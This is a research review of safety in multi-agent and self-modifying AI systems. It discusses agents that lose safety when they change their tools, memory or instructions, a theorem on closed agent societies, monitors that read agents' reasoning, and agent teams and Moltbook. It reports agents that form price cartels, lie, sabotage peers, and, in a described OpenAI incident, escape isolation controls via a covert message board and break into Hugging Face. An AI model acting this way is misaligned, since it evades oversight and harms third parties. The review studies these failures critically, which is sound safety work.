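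The changed assistants acted unsafely on 316 of 720 tests (44%), and the unchanged ones on none. The contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose the tests. They kept tasks that the unchanged assistant handled safely, then reworded them up to five times, looking for versions where only the changed assistant failed. A fairer comparison includes the versions they discarded. On 3,435 attempts each, the changed assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Even this set comes from a search for failures, so neither rate applies to normal use, but the eight-point gap is far too large to be chance.

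The share of tasks completed rose from 36% to 47% on the selected tests. Changes to tools led to failures on 56% of those tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. For example, one assistant rewrote a tool to hide private details only on request instead of by default. Kimi failed most often (61%) and GPT-5.6 Luna least often (30%). Kimi also judged every test, but its own high failure rate suggests that it didn't grade itself leniently.

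### Can a closed society stay safe?

These experiments show that safety often falls when agents change themselves. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this decline is unavoidable in a closed society. They claim that no society of agents can meet three conditions at once: the agents keep learning from their interactions, they receive no correction from people or other outside sources, and they stay aligned with human values.

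The argument describes human standards as an ideal distribution π\*, which gives every possible text the probability it ought to have. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents after round t. In an isolated society, the next state depends on the current one and on chance, and the agents never consult π\* again. The data processing inequality then gives

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who summarises a summary without seeing the book can't add information about the book. But someone who copies the summary word for word doesn't lose any either. The inequality says that information about human standards can't grow in a closed loop, and it allows the information to stay the same forever.

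Suppose nurses prefer one of two replies to the daughter, and an outsider has no idea which. If the agents' recommendation matches the nurses' preference 90% of the time, it gives the outsider 0.53 bits of information. If the agents then copy their recommendation once, with a 5% chance of switching to the other reply, the match falls to 86% and the information to 0.42 bits. If they copy it without mistakes, both figures stay the same, however many rounds follow.

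Agents can also provide information about a standard without following it. Agents that recommended the wrong reply 90% of the time would provide the same 0.53 bits, because the outsider could reverse their advice. If those agents instead chose replies by coin toss, the information would drop to zero, but their advice would improve from 10% to 50% correct.

To preserve a closed society's information, its designers could, for example, store a written standard in a file that no agent can edit, or keep an unchanged copy of the original model to review each update. Either would be part of the starting state, so neither breaks the isolation condition. Wang and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which software regularly compares the agents with the original model and undoes changes that go too far. If that worked, an isolated society could remain safe. They might reply that the society would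 no longer be evolving continuously, but the proof contains no definition of continuous improvement that would settle the point.

A fixed standard wouldn't solve everything, because it could be vague or agents could learn to satisfy only its wording. Still, Constitutional AI is a partial counterexample. A fixed list of principles replaced human labels for harm, although Bai and colleagues still used human data for helpfulness and ran only a short loop.

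### The finite-sampling step

To show that safety actually declines, Wang and colleagues add a second argument. In each round the agents write N texts and retrain on them. If a kind of safe reply has probability q, the chance that it never appears among the N texts is

(1 − q)ᴺ ≤ e^(−Nq).

A kind of reply that makes up one in a thousand is missing from a set of 1,000 texts 37% of the time, while one that makes up one in a hundred is almost never missing. If it is missing, nothing in the new data directly supports it.

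A model may keep an ability that it hasn't recently practised, so missing data doesn't by itself make the reply less likely. The paper therefore assumes that when neither the reply nor anything similar appears in the data, the reply's expected probability after training is at most (1 − η) times the old one, plus a remainder, where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't prove this decline, and a large enough remainder would cancel it.

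Sampling also loses rare harmful replies as easily as rare safe ones. In the simplest case, the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of replies in its latest sample. If 90% of replies are safe, the expected share in the next round is still 90%, which makes the share a martingale, like the beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. Chance moves the share up and down until one kind of reply disappears for good. Nine times out of ten, only safe replies remain, so average safety across runs doesn't change even though variety declines.

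The paper's measure of safety counts this loss of variety as harm. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the agents rarely write something that the ideal distribution often includes. A society that never does harm can therefore score as much less safe than one that sometimes does. Suppose the ideal is an even split between two good replies. A society that gives the first reply 99% of the time and the second 1% has a divergence of 1.61, while one that gives each good reply 45% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.11.

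The assumption may still hold in many real loops. A model that trains only on coding tasks never practises refusing, and the refusals of Shao and colleagues' Coder models did collapse. But whether an unpractised habit fades depends on the training method and has to be tested by experiment. The paper's formal conclusion is that isolated societies "typically" degrade under these conditions, which is much weaker than the "always" in its full title.

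### Measurements in closed systems

Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both trained on the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

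In the system that changed its weights, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The system that changed its memory lost resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

These results fit the prediction but don't test the explanation. They include no comparison with a similar system that received outside correction, so isolation might not be the cause. The update rule in the proof also has every agent retrain to imitate sampled text, whereas one of these systems used reinforcement learning and the other left the weights unchanged.

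Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and the model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. When they trained it the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts instead, it scored 21.4%. With lighter training, the Reddit version did slightly worse than the Moltbook one. Without the Reddit comparison, the fall could have been mistaken for an effect of learning from agents.

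Wang and colleagues present Moltbook as a closed society and cite troubling threads from it, but those threads can't confirm their theorem, which is about isolated agents that keep learning. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that a person with the right access key could post as any registered agent, and one of Wang and colleagues' own examples starts with a user urging AIs to go on strike. Posting there also doesn't retrain the underlying models. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the agents hardly adapted to one another, which makes continuous evolution doubtful.

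### Drift in a simulation

In Rath's (2026) simulations of long-running agents, reported in *Agent Drift*, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and people have to step in three times as often. Rath modelled 847 workflows in areas such as financial analysis, using assumed behaviour for GPT-4 and Claude models. The limitations section is easy to misread as describing real systems that Rath monitored, because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months.

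The drop in success is also a difference between workflows that had already drifted and workflows that had stayed stable, as measured by an index Rath designed. The index includes how often people intervene, so the rise in interventions is partly built into the comparison. The three remedies (summarising old history, sending work to stable agents and adding examples of early good behaviour) together cut drift by 81.5%, but this result is simulated too. The paper is a useful list of things to monitor, but it contains no evidence about how often real agents drift or how well the remedies would work.

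### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each pathway. The table covers the three where they had measured safety before the loop.

| Remedy | Measure | Before loop | After loop | With remedy | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on 1,000 answer pairs | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 72% |
| Prompt: memories are "for reference only" | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
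| Prompt: avoid unsafe answers when choosing | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

Safety training restored the largest share of what was lost, but it had the smallest loss to repair and used outside data about safe answers. The memory prompt lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4% in the cases with misleading records, and it didn't reduce the agent's success on the 50 software faults.

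For outside tools, prompting agents to check for danger raised their refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used only malicious projects, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones the agents would also refuse. When Zhao and colleagues let agents save their refusals as well as their successes, the agents did less harm but also refused more harmless requests.

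Das and colleagues used a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning before the assistant acts. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the tool is at fault. False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where harmful outputs are rarer. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, the same monitor would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 95 safe ones.

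Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but test none. Some would end the agents' isolation, for example, by having people review a sample of their texts or by adding real-world data. Others would keep the system closed, for example, by restoring an earlier version or deleting old memories.

Chen and colleagues note in their survey that repair is harder to demonstrate than failure, because one bad output proves a problem exists, while a lasting repair has to hold everywhere the saved material might resurface. For instance, deleting the note about reassuring replies would not remove anything agents had already based on it. Shao and colleagues measured agents straight after each remedy, so their results can't show whether safety would fall again once the loop resumed.

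## Agent teams in realistic workplaces and in deployment

The experiments so far mostly isolate one kind of influence. Agents at work also divide up jobs, approve one another's output and answer to different people, so several kinds of influence can act at once. Researchers have studied this in staged workplaces and in deployed systems, but they can usually compare a team with a single agent only in the staged workplaces.

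### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to groups of agents with different roles and a shared goal. Ten of the tasks were set in a consultancy. A client asked for a business plan, and agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them, the communication director, wrote the proposal. The researchers based each request on a case where a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities that paid late fees and kept refinancing.

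The other two tasks were set in a software team, where a project manager split the job into tickets and the coders approved one another's work. One was to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases. For the consultancy, seven AI judges scored each proposal on its business value and on an ethics rubric adapted from Claude's constitution. The table shows the organisation's score minus the score of a single agent running on the same model, with both scored from 0 to 100.

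| Task | Ethics: Opus 4.1 | Ethics: Opus 4.5 | Business: Opus 4.1 | Business: Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −48.3 | −4.5 | +55.0 | +6.2 |
| News recommendations | −14.2 | −14.2 | +8.7 | +9.8 |
| Sepsis treatment | −15.4 | −0.7 | +16.3 | +1.3 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations got better business results than a single agent but behaved less ethically on all three tasks. With Opus 4.5, released a few months later, the difference in ethics almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, the newer model's ethics score was 21 points higher both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two stayed the same. A model that behaves better alone may therefore also behave better in a team, but the team can still behave worse than the single agent.

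Single agents refused requests more often than teams, and a refusal gets a top ethics score. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the consultancy gap, which shrinks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 1-to-7 scale when they are excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also gave single agents higher ethics scores, 72 to 38 on a 100-point scale. AI judges scored the same proposals 85 to 42, a larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much the raters would have agreed.

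The business scores are harder to interpret. Under the rubric, a proposal loses points for switching to a "more generic or ethical problem" than the client's and gains them for having the most aggressive timeline. A consultant that talks the bank out of a predatory plan is therefore almost certain to lose business points. The scores on the software tasks don't have this problem, and the business gaps on those tasks were much smaller with Opus 4.1.

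The results also varied between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large ethics gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organisation. GPT-5-mini organisations often had worse business results than a single agent because the agents failed to format emails correctly. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings, and the evidence supports that.

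### How a team loses a rule

Based on the transcripts, Shen and colleagues propose two causes. One is that dividing up the work can separate an agent from the rules that apply to it. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those asked only for financial projections or a web search did their part without considering the ethics. Single agents saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

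In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying the system would minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both figures exceeded the 5% limit in the instructions.

This may have been a misunderstanding rather than a decision to put views before accuracy. The documentation called the program a "Misinformation Detection and Content Recommendation System", and an agent that saw only the detection part could easily have written the code to put the most suspicious articles first for human moderators to review. The approval step didn't catch the problem in either case.

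The other proposed cause is that well-behaved agents fail to correct their colleagues. When consultants objected to a plan, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections were less likely to reach the agent writing the proposal. Some agents added a safeguard to a harmful plan instead of opposing it. The organisation's plan for the bank still targeted postcodes with low household incomes, and it recommended keeping documents to defend the practice to regulators. A single agent given the same request refused it and suggested clearer fees and help with budgeting.

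Software reviewers also approved work too readily, often just running the existing tests before approving the ticket. In another run of the news task, a coder asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

These transcripts show that both failures happened, but not how much of the gap each one caused. Researchers could test the effect of dividing the work by copying the full list of rules into every ticket, and the effect of failed correction by requiring the communication director to answer every objection before finishing. Some of the gap might also come from the organisation spending longer on a profitable plan, which they could test by having one consultant revise its own proposal for as many turns as the organisation takes.

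Changing who reported to whom seems to matter less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and found that structure had only small effects on the ethics and business scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. Even a few such agents lowered an organisation's ethics score without a matching gain in its business score.

### Copies that make the same choice

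In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found that agents running on one model often make nearly the same choice even when they have thousands of options. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When told to build something impressive, more than half of a group chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that compiles itself. The agents in this group could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

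A habit that is harmless in one agent can cause serious problems when a group shares it. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that checked for a free place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's plan might have worked if the others had chosen differently.

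Similar choices can also look like an agreement. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched prices to the penny using a public list of offers. The private messages are clear evidence that the sellers influenced one another, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because copies of one model with the same costs might settle on the same price independently.

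Working together did have benefits. In the search for security flaws described at the start, the 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group was about three times as productive per token, but roughly half of its discoveries were in places where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. Within the assigned areas, the two methods were about equally productive. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the main benefit may have been that the group could choose where to search.

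Agents can also avoid conflict by hardly working together. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but conflicts between the changes kept most of them out of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

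### Trusting too much and too little

An agent that relies on its peers needs to detect when one of them is wrong. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

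Newer models generally noticed more of the lies. As the unreliable scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a peer who is right. This can lead a group to the wrong choice in the hidden-profile task described earlier, where only one agent knows each decisive fact. If an agent mentions such a fact, the others have to take it seriously even though they can't confirm it. Only Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly.

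More scepticism would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile task harder. Suppose an agent hears claims that only one peer supports, and half of them are true. Let a be the chance that it accepts a true one and b the chance that it accepts a false one. Its accuracy is then

(a + 1 − b) / 2.

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the agent is right 70% of the time. If a warning makes it more sceptical of every claim, a might fall to 0.6 and b to 0.2, and it would still be right 70% of the time. Its accuracy improves only if the gap between a and b grows. For example, if it learned to spot more false claims and b fell to 0.2 while a stayed at 0.8, it would be right 80% of the time.

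Mythos 5 led on both tests, which it couldn't have done just by being more suspicious. But the two tests require different skills. An agent can catch the lying scout by comparing reports, but it can't do that with a fact that only one peer holds. It then needs another reason to believe the peer, such as the peer's record or a way to check the fact itself. Anthropic points out that people have reputations, courts and peer review to help with this, while most agents meet as strangers.

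Training agents to resist manipulation can also have side effects. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Claude models that lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, but because it removed them together, it's unclear how much each had contributed.

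Distrust between agents can also escalate. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and sabotaging one another's work. Each attack gave the others a reason to retaliate. Agents running on Mythos 5 agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though some had first used force. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a person to decide.

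### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the longest first-hand accounts of an agent team. It describes a small shop that an agent called Claudius ran for the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it gave too many discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius also needed the manager's approval for financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

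After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price rather than part of it. The manager turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved nearly 90% of them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager, and suggests that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This fits the correlated errors that researchers have measured between models.

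Staff also sometimes found that the two agents had been chatting all night. The conversations had drifted far from running a shop, with each agent answering the other's congratulations on their achievements with grander ones until they reached "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

On another occasion, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager, a second agent, both liked the idea, and the manager began to set out the terms. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan.

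Anthropic credits much of the shop's improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. An agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. But the shop got newer models, better tools and new instructions during the same period, and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so it's unclear from the account how much any one change helped. The account is better evidence of what can go wrong, because the onion contract and the all-night conversations happened regardless of what caused the profits.

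### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, gives researchers far more data but even less control. By February 2026 it had over two million registered agents, which could post, comment and vote. If agents conform there as they do in experiments, their posts should change in response to votes and to what they read.

Li and colleagues looked for both effects. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring ones. On average they weren't, and shuffling the scores barely changed the results. The researchers also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on, and the results largely matched those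 for random posts from the same day.

The network as a whole didn't converge either. The average subject of the posts settled within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before, and no agents stayed influential for long. However, these tests compare subject matter and wording, so they wouldn't detect an agent that grew more willing to break a rule while writing about the same things.

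Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*, which studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They found that 71% of the agents they could compare wrote posts that matched their stated persona less closely after their most popular post than before it. The researchers interpret this as a response to social rewards.

It could also be an effect of time. Agents' posts and comments moved away from their personas during their first week anyway, and Feng and colleagues did not compare the popular post with a randomly chosen one. The network also changed a lot that month. Commands for trading a new token made up 57% of all posts in the data, and most appeared on a single day, 9 February. An agent that started posting these commands after its most popular post would seem to have drifted from its persona even if votes had no effect on it. The shuffled scores in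 the other study provide the missing comparison, so its finding that agents adapt little to votes is more convincing.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and found that agents replied with warnings more often to posts containing instructions than to other posts. About 18% of the posts contained instructions. Most replies were neutral, and explicit approval was more common overall than warnings.

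The study identified instructions and warnings by keywords. Words such as "use", "run" and "should" marked a post as an instruction, so harmless advice counted along with dangerous commands. A comment with the word "risky" could count as a warning even if it agreed with a post about security. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent followed an instruction. Their result is some evidence that agents comment on risk, but not that these comments made anyone safer.

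The token-trading posts were a clearer nuisance. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in forums meant for other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. There were more than 356,000 trading posts on 9 February alone. The researchers didn't test whether the complaints changed anything.

These findings could occur even if the agents adapted little. A model trained to point out risks may warn an unfamiliar agent about a dangerous command without having learned to do so from a group, and the warned agent may carry on as before. To show that the network was enforcing a norm, researchers would need evidence that warnings changed what the warned agents did next.

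### Why Moltbook looks so different from the laboratory

In most experiments, software puts peers' answers into an agent's context just before the agent answers the same question. An agent on Moltbook has its own context and reads only a small part of what others post, often on subjects unrelated to its own next post. In the experiments on cheating, by contrast, agents saw a teammate's working solution to the problem they were trying to solve.

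Feedback on Moltbook is also weak. Feng and colleagues report that 66% of posts received no comments and that only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other's posts. Unlike the label "accepted" in the cheating experiments, a vote doesn't determine whether an agent has finished its task, and agents may not check the votes on their old posts.

Moltbook is a poor test of the argument that isolated, self-changing societies must become less safe. Most of its agents have human owners, who can write an agent's persona and change its instructions. An agent that reads the same persona at the start of every session has a fixed point to return to, which would limit drift. An owner could also cause a sudden change that looks like the influence of other agents, and people may have written some of the posts.

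The studies were also short. Li and colleagues published theirs on 19 February, about three weeks after the network's first posts. The simulated refund agent described earlier became much less safe only at round 60, so a study that ended earlier would have missed the change. A longer study of Moltbook might still find little influence, but studies of three or four weeks can't rule out slow drift.

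### Agents that pointed to their peers

The most serious case of agents influencing one another outside experiments designed to study this occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a very hard cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

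OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident, including agents adopting goals from one another. In one example, an agent recognised that an action wasn't authorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Anderson cites a similar case from a talk by OpenAI's researchers, in which an agent gave "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as grounds for carrying on. This resembles the cheating experiments, where agents took a teammate's accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed.

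Other agents resisted. Some read the board, called what was happening unethical and left. One asked the group to approve or veto an email to a dataset's owner, and a peer rejected the idea. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Messages from peers could therefore restrain an agent as well as encourage it, although the group as a whole went much further than its task allowed.

Anderson warns that the strength of this influence is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used their peers' conduct to justify something they were doing anyway. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the system, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents also had a strong reason to look for help, because OpenAI's models had never solved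 198 of the test's 898 problems. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

The agents also ran under unusual conditions, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have and nobody monitoring their reasoning. In a later test, using ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident shows that agents can draw one another into serious misconduct, but its numbers don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

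### Telling influence from selection

Agents in contact may behave alike because they influence one another, because similar agents seek each other out, or because they face the same situation. Records of a working system often fit all three explanations.

Selection alone can produce a very large difference between groups of agents. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents are inclined to cheat, and half of these find a message board, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. The board then has 500 inclined agents and 180 others, so 74% of its members are inclined to cheat, compared with about 5% of the agents that never found it. Someone who compared the two groups might conclude that the board had made its members more inclined to cheat, even if it had not changed any agent's behaviour.

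Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise, and they call this contagion. But some subjects provoke hostility themselves, so agents arguing about one of them might have been just as hostile without reading the original post.

Logs show the order of events, so they can still rule out influence if an agent acted before it could have read the message. A single well-documented case in the logs is also enough to prove that a failure is possible. An agent's written reasoning helps identify what may have influenced it, but the reasoning can be incomplete, and investigators tend to quote the most striking passages.

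A replay would better test whether the "GO" message caused the paused agent to continue. Researchers could take the agent's saved context up to just before the message and run the model from that point many times in a sealed simulation, including the message in a random half of the runs. If the agent continued in 80% of the runs with the message and 30% of the others, the message would clearly matter to an agent in that position. The replay wouldn't show how many agents would get into that position, so researchers would also have to give a random half of the agents access to a message board from the start and compare all the agents in the two halves, including those that never used it.
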